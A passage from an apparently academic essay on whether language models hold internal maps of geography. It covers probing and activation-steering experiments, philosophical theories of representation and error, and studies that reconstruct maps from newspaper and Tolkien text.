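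A model could also store separate facts, such as the distance between Madrid and Lisbon, without giving either city a position. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that models inferring unstated relationships mostly stored links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing all the items in one coordinate system. Changing the stored links produced "false memories" and predictable changes in behaviour. If models store geography the same way, changing the link between Madrid and Lisbon could leave the distance from either city to Rome unchanged. The test therefore needs questions about several other cities, in different directions.

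No one seems to have published this test for real places, but two earlier studies did parts of it. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions in Llama 2's activations that predicted the model's own answers about six properties, including birth year, latitude and longitude. When they moved the activation for the philosopher Karl Popper along a birth-year direction, the model's answer changed from 1902 to later years such as 1929 and 1957. With the best of six directions, the answers ranged from 1880 to 2012 and rose almost steadily.

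The same kind of change raised the model's stated population for the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the whole world. The direction clearly controls how large a number the model gives, but the model doesn't seem to adjust its other information about the town. Heinzerling and Inui asked only about the property they were changing, so we don't know whether making Popper younger would also change the model's answers about who was alive at the same time.

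El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, came closer by changing one fact and asking a question that depends on it. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two people was born or died first, or which of two places had the higher latitude, then moved the second name's activation along the matching direction. For births and deaths, this reversed the model's answer much more often than a random change did, and the same was true for births in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. However, they counted every reversal without checking whether the move should have caused it.

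For latitude, the effect was close to that of a random change. The model was also bad at comparing latitudes. With the best prompts, it stated 72% of latitudes correctly to the whole degree, but it was right only 56% of the time when comparing two places, where guessing would score 50%. The comparisons used only places whose latitudes it had stated correctly, so it had the information it needed but mostly failed to use it, at least when answering directly. A probe's R² for latitude in this experiment was above 0.8, which did not reveal this problem.

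The changes also stopped working about halfway up the layers. By then, the model may already have copied the relevant information from the name to later tokens in the question. The best-known decoded maps come from 60% of the way up, so they could be accurate readings of activations that no longer affect this kind of answer. Researchers should try the shift at several layers, including early ones.

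More recent experiments test related abilities, but not knowledge of real geography:

- *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) changed activations in Llama-3.2-3B along directions for "left", "right", "above" and "below". The positions came from sentences in the prompt, such as one that puts a watch to the right of a radio.
- *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that replacing activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B reliably moved its answers toward a different spatial outcome. But the spatial information was fragile, had little influence on the model's decisions, and wasn't shared across tasks.

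The way you move the activation matters too. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied ordered concepts, including weekdays and months, whose activations lie along curves. Distances along the curve matched changes in the model's behaviour better than straight-line distances did. If the activations for place names lie on a curved surface, a long move in a straight line could produce an activation unlike that of any real place, and a confused answer would then be little evidence about the map. Small moves, or moves that pass through the activations of real places, would reduce this risk.

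The same method could test an existing distortion. Researchers could choose the town with the largest unexplained error on a decoded map and ask the model how far it is from a dozen cities. If the distances fit the town's true position, the model isn't relying on the decoded position for these answers. If they fit the decoded position, the researchers could shift the activation until the probe decodes the true position, then ask again. If all the distances improved at once, that would be good evidence that the model had been using a wrong map.

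## When a wrong position counts as misrepresentation

Suppose a probe places Nairobi 1,000 kilometres too far north, at the Ethiopian city of Jimma, and the model relies on that position. The model misrepresents where Nairobi is only if the activation the probe reads is about where Nairobi is. The activation could instead be about which words tend to appear near the city's name.

Philosophers call this the problem of content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it as the question of what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. If a state simply represented whatever causes it, it could never be wrong. For example, if a horse seen in poor light triggered your "cow" state, horses would be among its causes, so the state would mean "cow or horse" and be correct. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation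 in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. The activation for Nairobi was caused only by text, so on this simple causal view it would represent how people write about Nairobi and could never be wrong about the city's latitude.

### Content and target

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains how a representation can be wrong by distinguishing its *content*, which is what it specifies, from its *target*, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. An error is a mismatch between the two.

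His example is a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. It needs to describe the board after those moves, but it describes a slightly different board, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects the line of play. The description is accurate for the stalemated board, and is an error only because the program uses it to represent another board.

In the same way, an activation that represents "7.7° N, 36.8° E", the coordinates of Jimma, becomes an error when the model uses it for the location of Nairobi. Error in this sense also differs from falsehood. If you ask for a story in which Nairobi lies in the Ethiopian highlands, the target is that imaginary city, and using Nairobi's real coordinates would be an error.

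Cummins says that targets come from mechanisms whose function is to represent a particular thing. In a chess program, a variable named CURRENT_POSITION is part of such a mechanism because the rest of the program treats whatever is stored there as the current position. He ties the target to this design assumption rather than to whatever would help the system succeed, because a wrong representation can lead to success by luck. This is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody created a variable called "location of the city". You would have to work out the target from how later layers treat the activation, or from how training shaped it.

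Cummins holds that a representation's content is intrinsic to it, and that use determines only its target. Other philosophers think use also helps determine whether a representation has content at all.

### Similarity that explains success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, propose that an internal structure represents something when its similarity to that thing helps cause the system's success. If nothing else changes, the system should then do better at its task as the similarity increases and worse as it decreases.

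Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where certain cells fire when the rat is in certain places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity resembles the layout of a maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine distorting that pattern by a known amount. If the rat relies on the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food, roughly in proportion to the distortion. You could undo the damage by rebuilding the maze to match the distorted map. The map itself would not have changed, so the rat's success must depend on the match between map and maze.

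The previous section's test for Madrid would work here too. If moving Nairobi's activation toward the city's true position steadily improved the model's answers about distances, the wrong position would explain the earlier failures.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski contrast maps with detectors such as the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The strip's shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 34 than its shape at 17, but the thermostat would still work if the shapes were scrambled, as long as each one switched the heating correctly. Similarly, a model might use its activation for "Nairobi" only to retrieve Kenya, Swahili and the shilling. How that activation relates to the one for Kampala would then be irrelevant, and if a probe found Nairobi out of place, that would not be an error in the model.

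### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives an exact definition of matching structure. A relation $V$ among internal states corresponds to a relation $H$ among things in the world if some function $f$ pairs states with things so that

$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

for every pair of states. Here $v_i$ could be the activation for Nairobi and $v_j$ the one for Kampala. $V$ could be "within a certain distance along two directions in the activations", and $H$ could be "within 600 kilometres of each other".

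Such correspondences are everywhere. Shea points out that under some pairing, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the towns, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. The survey was an achievement because it produced a match that people could use. He therefore also requires that the system's processing respond systematically to $V$, and that $H$ matter to the tasks the system performs. The correspondence then gives the states their content if it explains how the system performs those tasks, and the explanation doesn't depend on a correspondence with something else.

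Orderly signals alone don't meet these conditions. Honeybees dance to show other bees the direction of nectar, and similar dances stand for similar directions. But a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with other dances, so Shea denies that the dances together work like a map. Each dance can still represent the wrong direction.

A language model could be wrong about Nairobi without having a map. If a later layer reads a single value for latitude and the model wrongly writes that Nairobi is north of the equator, that value may be a false signal, regardless of how it relates to the values for other cities. It should therefore be easier to show that a model misrepresents one city than that it has a distorted map.

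### An argument in four premises

The case for saying that a model misrepresents the Earth with a distorted map has four premises:

1. The model has states arranged like places.
2. It uses that arrangement to perform its task.
3. The Earth is the target of the arrangement.
4. The arrangement differs from the Earth's in a way that counts as an error.

The claim about arrangement is true at a coarse scale, since probes put most towns in roughly the right part of the world. It has to be mostly true for the argument to work, because a structure that hardly resembles a region isn't a map of it, even a bad one. The positions decoded for places in New York City were little better than those predicted from the spelling of their names, so it makes little sense to say that the model misplaces Queens.

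The evidence that models use their internal maps is better for dates than for places, and the theories also require the model to respond to relations between activations. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams gives an example from work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that models answer a question about Poland's capital partly by adding a particular vector to an activation, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector where the model was about to write "China", the output tended toward "Beijing". The vector often made the right capital more likely without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. So models seem to use one relation between countries and capitals, but this isn't evidence that they use distances. Williams argues that researchers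 have to test each relation separately.

### Is the Earth the target?

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and nothing in that process checks where Nairobi is.

Bender and Koller made a well-known version of this objection with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of the people. It may send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and can't connect the word to one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

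The story is most persuasive if representing something requires contact with it. Structural theories don't require it, and the philosopher Anders Søgaard has used structural correspondence to answer Bender and Koller. But Williams argues that a version of the objection survives. If content depends on what makes a system succeed, we need to know what counts as success for a language model.

He illustrates the difficulty by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that also answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but the same model has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

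Williams follows Shea in choosing between these descriptions by looking at what reinforced the behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. The habit survived because those things were usually food, so the frog fails when it catches something inedible. A language model's initial training reinforces behaviour that predicts the next word well, whether or not the sentence is true. If writers regularly described Nairobi as though it were in southern Ethiopia, a position near Jimma would help the model predict their sentences, so training would reinforce that position.

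Shea requires that the correspondence explain success directly, which makes the problem worse. The activations may match the Earth only because they match patterns in the text, which match the Earth. If the match with the text explains the model's success, the activations more plausibly represent the text than the Earth.

A good reply is that the parts of a system can have different targets from the whole. In Cummins's account, a visual system that represents the layout of a room can contain simpler mechanisms that represent edges. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski similarly define a component's function by what it contributes to the larger mechanism, as the heart contributes to circulation by pumping. A language model's overall task could be to predict text while one of its parts has the function of tracking where places are.

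Such a part would be useful because a single position could help the model predict sentences about flight times, sunset times, rainfall and the drive to the coast, including sentences nobody had written before. The model could use the true position even when the likely continuation is false. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real facts and then adjust its answer away from them.

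This shows only that the Earth could be a target. A model could also predict those sentences from separate associations between words, without working out a position. Both methods predict well as long as the associations agree with geography. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests looking at cases where the associations and geography disagree. A system that works with content should follow the content even when word statistics favor a different answer.

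One such test is to move Nairobi's activation from Jimma to its true position and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text that mentions the city. If its predictions improve, the wrong position was a failure even by the standard of predicting text, because it didn't match the Earth. If they get worse, the position near Jimma was doing what training had shaped it to do. Chen and colleagues' experiment on moving cities, described in the previous section, doesn't show which is true. Williams notes that they counted how many countries their models named correctly, although the models were trained only to predict text. He thinks they should have measured how probable the answers were.

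The premise is more plausible for chatbots. Developers often train them further on people's judgements of which answers are helpful and honest, so a model can be penalised for an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that this training can give a model tasks that involve tracking the truth, and says Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar view. The Pythia models had no such training, whereas the globe jacob_drori decoded came from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

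If training history determines content, two models could place Nairobi at Jimma in exactly the same way, and only the one with further training might be wrong about Kenya. Anyone who finds this odd result unacceptable has a reason to doubt that training history determines content. But it isn't clear what else would make a text-only model's internal map represent the Earth.

### How much error a map can bear

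No useful map is perfectly accurate. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out that maps are deliberately simplified and even distorted, because more detailed maps take more effort to make and use. They expect greater similarity between a map and its territory to improve success only up to a point. Shea also allows the correspondence to be approximate. If two places are roughly as far apart as a rat's map implies, the map can still explain why the rat takes a nearly optimal route.

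How much an error matters therefore depends on the task. Jimma and Nairobi are at almost the same longitude and in the same time zone, so placing one at the other's position, an error of about 1,000 kilometres, wouldn't affect an answer about local time. It would affect an answer about hemispheres, since Nairobi is just south of the equator and Jimma is north of it. On these theories, a model could have an adequate map for the tasks that shaped it and still give poor answers when someone uses it to plan a journey.

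### Changes of scale

Some distortions are not errors, even large ones. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is actually 14 times larger. But the map doesn't mislead a navigator who knows how it works. It draws a place at latitude $\varphi$ at height

$$y = \ln \tan\left(\frac{\pi}{4} + \frac{\varphi}{2}\right)$$

and you can reverse the formula to recover the latitude exactly. As Tversky (1992), in *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, observes, every flat map distorts the globe, but the true sizes and positions are recoverable because the distortion follows a formula.

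A linear probe could make such a scale look like an error in the model when the error lies entirely in the probe. Suppose a model stored latitudes as heights on a Mercator map and its later layers used them correctly. A linear probe that was right at the equator and at 60° N would place a city whose true latitude is 30° N at 25° N, some 550 kilometres too far south.

Logarithmic years may be a similar choice of scale. If a model stored the logarithm of how long ago something happened, 1590 and 1600 would be very close together, but a later layer could still compute the ten-year gap. Random errors would make distant dates less precise without shifting them in one direction. An error of 0.05 in the logarithm, for example, amounts to about one year for an event 25 years ago and 22 years for an event 425 years ago. To test whether the squeezing is an error, you would ask the model how many years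 separate 1590 and 1600, not how similar they are.

Taken too far, this defence would mean that no map is ever wrong, because you could excuse any mistake by inventing a suitable scale, such as one that moves Nairobi 1,000 kilometres south and leaves every other city in place. Shea rules this out by requiring that later processing respond to relations among the states according to common principles. He criticises the psychologist Randy Gallistel for accepting correspondences that exist only because of how a system interprets each symbol, since a table with a separate entry for every symbol would then qualify.

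A single misplaced city is hard to explain as a choice of scale if the model places Kampala and Mombasa correctly. A smooth stretch across all of East Africa could be a choice of scale, provided that later layers correct for it. Lost detail can't be explained this way, because if a model gives every town in Kenya the same position, no formula can separate them again.

### Errors in people's mental maps

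Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people's geographical mistakes come from distorted mental maps. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, asked people for the direction from one city to another. Most thought Reno, Nevada, was east of San Diego, California, but Reno is more than 200 kilometres further west.

Stevens and Coupe explain the error without assuming a distorted map. They propose that people store the relation between two places explicitly only when both belong to the same larger unit. For cities in different states, people infer the direction from the positions of the states. California is generally west of Nevada, so they conclude that San Diego is west of Reno. Their stored beliefs about which state each city is in and roughly how the states lie may all be true. The inference fails because southern California extends far enough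 east that San Diego is actually east of Reno.

A wrong answer about Nairobi could arise in the same way, from true stored facts and a bad inference. The human error could also affect the model's training. If the people who judge its answers believe that Reno is east of San Diego, they will reward it for agreeing.

Other errors look more like real distortions of a map. Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, predicted that people would remember neighbouring landmasses as more closely aligned than they are. Europe lies further north than many Americans think, and 64% of the students she asked wrongly put Monaco south of Chicago. When she showed 115 students a true map of the Americas and an altered one with South America moved west, under North America, 65% chose the altered map as more correct. Someone whose internal map had shifted in this way would make these mistakes. But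 Tversky allows that people could align the landmasses either when they store the map or when they draw conclusions from it.

In her 1992 review, Tversky describes results that are harder to reconcile with any single map. Students judged ordinary buildings to be closer to a campus landmark than the landmark was to those buildings, although on a map the distance is the same both ways. In another experiment, people in Michigan estimated distances between American cities while imagining themselves on the east or west coast. They exaggerated the distances between cities near the imagined viewpoint, so the distortion changed with the viewpoint. Tversky concludes that cognitive maps "may be impossible figures", meaning that what people know about a place may not fit together into anything you could draw.

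A decoded map can't reveal this kind of inconsistency. A probe gives each activation one position, so decoding each name once always produces a map you can draw, even if the model's knowledge is a collection of conflicting facts. A better test is to ask the model for the distances between thirty African cities, in both directions and from several imagined viewpoints, and search for one arrangement on the globe that fits all the answers. If the best arrangement fits closely and puts Nairobi near Jimma, the answers are consistent with a distorted map. If even the best arrangement fits badly, there may be no single map on which Nairobi is misplaced, even though many of the answers are wrong.

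## When a distorted map is an accurate record of the text

When a language model puts a town in the wrong place, one possible defence is that the model only mirrors its training text. The word "mirrors" can express either of two claims:

- The *causal claim* is that the distortion comes from the text. If people had written about the town differently, the model would have placed it differently.
- The *representational claim* is that the model's map is a map of the text. It represents which names appear in similar company, and it represents this correctly, so it contains no error.

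The causal claim can be true when the representational claim is false. Many seventeenth-century maps showed California as an island. If a publisher copied one of them perfectly into a new atlas, every error in the copy would come from the original, but the copy would still be wrong about the Earth, and a sailor who relied on it would look for a strait that doesn't exist. The same page would be accurate if a historian used it to find out what the old map looked like. Tracing a model's error to its text therefore doesn't show that the model has made no error.

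### Maps drawn from newspapers

You can draw a rough map from text without a probe. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, did this for 50 large American cities, using three to five million words from each of three newspapers. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph and compressed the table of counts to 300 numbers per word, a method called latent semantic analysis. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear alongside similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. Louwerse and Zwaan then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a flat map so that the distances between them matched the differences between their numbers as closely as possible.

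No real coordinates go into drawing these maps, so their resemblance to the United States must come from the newspapers.

| Newspaper | Correlation with longitude | Correlation with latitude | Correlation of whole map | Variation in the text's distances accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 62% |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 51% |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 52% |

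The whole-map correlation measures how well each map matches the real one after the best shift, rotation and change of scale. The last column measures how well the flat map reproduces the distances between the cities' vectors. Each map is therefore scored against both the Earth and the newspaper. The *New York Times* map is a tolerable record of the newspaper's associations but a very poor map of the country, since its squared whole-map correlation is 8%. The comparison favours the text, because multidimensional scaling chose the positions to fit it, but it shows that a map's accuracy depends on what the map is supposed to match.

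News articles often begin with a city and its state, which could make cities in the same state look alike. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often the cities appeared within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, so this newspaper convention can't be the whole explanation.

These maps also don't show which way is north. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a map from its mirror image, and *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022) describes this as a limit of such work. If a language model held only similarities between place names, it would have no latitudes, correct or incorrect, and a probe would get the directions from the coordinates used to train the probe.

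Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on an almost blank sheet. The students' maps were much more accurate than the newspaper maps, with correlations of 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. They also resembled the newspaper maps, as you would expect if both resembled the real map. But *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* reports a closer connection, in which language statistics account for specific distortions in adults' judgements of where cities are.

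If people's errors come partly from what they read, the causal claim is partly true of people, but the representational claim still isn't. The researchers asked students where Seattle is, so a mark in the wrong place is an error about Seattle, whatever caused it, and not a correct representation of the *New York Times*.

### What a map of Middle-earth could be accurate about

An invented world has no physical terrain to compare with the map. In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) found that how often cities appeared together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted their longitude and latitude in Middle-earth.

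Such a map could be about the books' words or about the fictional land, and the two can differ. Bilbo lives in Hobbiton and later moves to Rivendell, so the books may associate those places more closely than the distance between them suggests. A map that put them side by side could match the word patterns but misrepresent Middle-earth, where the journey takes weeks. Louwerse and Benesh compared their results with the coordinates of Middle-earth, so that placement would be an error by their standard.

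They also compared people who had read Tolkien's texts with people who had memorised a map of Middle-earth. The two groups placed the cities in very similar positions, but the word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's. The readers seem to have learned where the cities were partly from patterns in the words.

This weakens one argument for the representational claim, namely that a language model can represent only text because it encounters only text. Tolkien's readers can represent the places in Middle-earth, though they too encounter it only through text (and perhaps the maps printed with it). But they already know what places and distances are, so the comparison doesn't prove that a language model can do the same.

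### Statements and associations

An accurate record of the text could capture either what writers state about places or which words they use together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated the two by inventing maps of 20 cities and generating true statements about them, such as "A is north of B". In some texts, every statement appeared equally often. In others, statements about cities close together appeared more often than statements about cities far apart.

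Four standard methods based on word statistics, including latent semantic analysis and GloVe, recovered the map in 23 of 24 tests when nearby cities appeared together more often. When all pairs appeared equally often, they succeeded in only 2, although the statements were just as true. The methods recorded which cities appeared together but captured little of what the sentences meant.

Avery and colleagues conclude that such methods need nearby cities to appear together more often than distant ones. That is probably too strong for ordinary text. Their invented texts contained only city names and a few words for directions or distances, with no equivalent of "ski" or "beach". Karkada and colleagues recovered the order of the months from the wider vocabulary of real text, without using any counts of months appearing together.

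A different kind of model can learn from the statements themselves. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 invented places over a grid 100 kilometres wide, then further trained a small Qwen2.5 model on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of places, but no coordinates. In the main test, the training text covered 80% of all possible pairs, so how often two names appeared together could reveal very little about the distance between them.

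The model's distance answers for the remaining pairs were off by 0.11% on average. A nonlinear probe located places left out of its own training with an average error of 1.2 kilometres, compared with 39 kilometres before the model's further training. So a transformer can build a map from what sentences state, at least when the text contains little besides such statements.

Some associations have no direct connection to location. Barenholtz looked for the words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and western places were closer to the names of American universities. A probe could learn to use British spelling as weak evidence of an eastern longitude. It might then place Belize, a former British colony in Central America, too far east.

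Barenholtz didn't test for this, but it would be a good case for the representational claim. No writer would have misplaced Belize, and Belize's vector would correctly record how people write about it. The mistake would occur only when the probe turned spelling into longitude. But if the model's later layers also treated British spelling as a sign that a place is in the east, the model would make the mistake too.

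### Can a record of the text be wrong?

The representational claim seems to make error impossible. Whether a model puts Nairobi near Jimma or near Oslo, a defender can say that the text must associate Nairobi with that city. The simple causal view of content had the same problem.

The best reply is to choose the standard before looking at the map. You could compute the corrected association table from the training text and compare the model's geometry with it. A model could then fail in several ways:

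- It could be too small. The Pythia models all learned from the same text collection, but *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* found larger errors in the smaller ones. Two models whose maps differ can't both be perfect records of the same pattern.
- Training could add a distortion, such as the drift in the vectors of rare words described earlier.
- The data could be unrepresentative. If a town appears in only four sentences, they may give a false impression of how people usually write about it. This is an error only if the map represents writing in general. If it represents those four sentences, the model may have recorded them perfectly.

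Models also seem to exaggerate patterns in what people write. Faisal and Anastasopoulos had models generate text in eight languages and counted the countries connected with the people, places and organisations it mentioned. The ten most common countries made up a larger share of mentions in the generated text than in a comparison set of news sentences, and the United States alone accounted for about 11.5%. But the researchers didn't compare the output with the models' training text, which could already have had the same imbalance.

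The reply therefore works, but its defender must say which pattern in the text the model represents. The months show why this is difficult. After Karkada and colleagues deleted the month-with-month counts, the embeddings still arranged the months in a calendar circle. That circle matches the calendar but not the edited counts. A much larger embedding would match the edited counts more closely and the calendar less closely.

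A defender could answer that the smaller embedding represents a broad pattern across the vocabulary, not the counts for individual pairs. But that pattern exists because people ski in winter and go to the beach in summer. If the embedding is judged against such a broad pattern, it is hard to say why it represents the text's seasonal pattern and not the seasons themselves.

### Changing the text

Changing the training text while keeping the places the same tests the causal claim. The three newspaper maps were an early version of this test. The *Los Angeles Times* map had larger errors than the two New York newspapers' maps in the West, but smaller errors in the Northeast and Midwest. The cities' real positions were the same for all three maps, so they can't explain why the errors changed with the newspaper.

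Each map was therefore relatively inaccurate near its newspaper's home, where you might expect the most detailed coverage. This evidence is weak, though, because only three of the cities were in the Northeast. Louwerse and Zwaan also put each map on a 100-point scale before measuring its errors, so one badly placed city could have shifted many others.

With language models, researchers could train two models of the same size on different collections of text, $A$ and $B$, and fit a probe to each using the same places. For each pair of places $i$ and $j$, they would compare

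$$D^A_{ij} - D^B_{ij} = b\,(T^A_{ij} - T^B_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the two places on a model's decoded map, $T$ is the distance predicted from word associations in its training text, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the associations don't explain. The real distance is the same for both models, so it cancels out. If $b$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small, the maps differ by about as much as the texts predict. If $b$ is close to 0, the differences between the maps come from something else. Comparing two models trained on the same text from different random starting points would show how much the maps vary by chance.

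For example, Spanish text probably associates Lima with Madrid more strongly than Finnish text does. If a model trained on Spanish placed the two cities 800 kilometres closer together than a model trained on Finnish did, the text would be the likely cause. Researchers could also rebalance a single collection, for instance by replacing articles about West Africa written in France with the same number written in West Africa. This would change the associations without changing how often the text mentions the region's towns.

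Asking one multilingual model in several languages is a weaker test, because the languages may share the same internal information. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) blended activations for the same fact about a city in two languages, such as English and Dutch, without a significant loss of accuracy. Faisal and Anastasopoulos got poorer country networks when they translated their sentences into other languages, but the models may have processed those languages less well. Skill varies by language even on tasks that require no knowledge of the Earth. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) gave models written descriptions of layouts and found that languages with similar scripts had similar patterns of results.

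Models trained on different languages could also make the same errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* notes that such models sometimes have nearly the same geometry, and asks whether this is because all languages describe the same world. If so, the shared part of their maps would be better evidence of a map of the Earth than the part that varies by language. But translated articles, or a probe that squeezes the edges of every map, could also produce shared errors.

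Park found this kind of agreement in his small transformers. Models trained on a single type of question about the same cities had very different internal geometries. Questions about angles produced a flat sheet, and questions about distances produced threads. Models trained on two or three types were much more alike, even when they had no type in common. Their similarity reached about 0.85 in the later layers examined, where 1 is a perfect match. Varied text might likewise make a language model's map reflect the world more and the habits of any one group of writers less. However, Park computed every answer from the true coordinates, so his data contained no systematic errors, and variety wouldn't correct a mistake that all writers share.

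Even if the errors followed the text perfectly, this would establish only the causal claim, since a copied atlas also changes when its source does. A harder test of the representational claim would combine the designs used by Avery and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues. Researchers could invent a country and draw two conflicting maps of it. They would write sentences stating the distances and directions from one map, and use the other to set how often each pair of towns appeared together.

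If the model's activations matched the map in the sentences, it would be hard to argue that they only record associations. If they matched the other map, the representational claim would be much more plausible. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* suggests a related experiment with real places, which is to fine-tune a model on a collection of atlases and see whether statements about borders change its geometry. The result might differ from place to place because people rarely write down the distance between two small towns. A model's geometry could reflect statements for well-known cities and associations for everywhere else.
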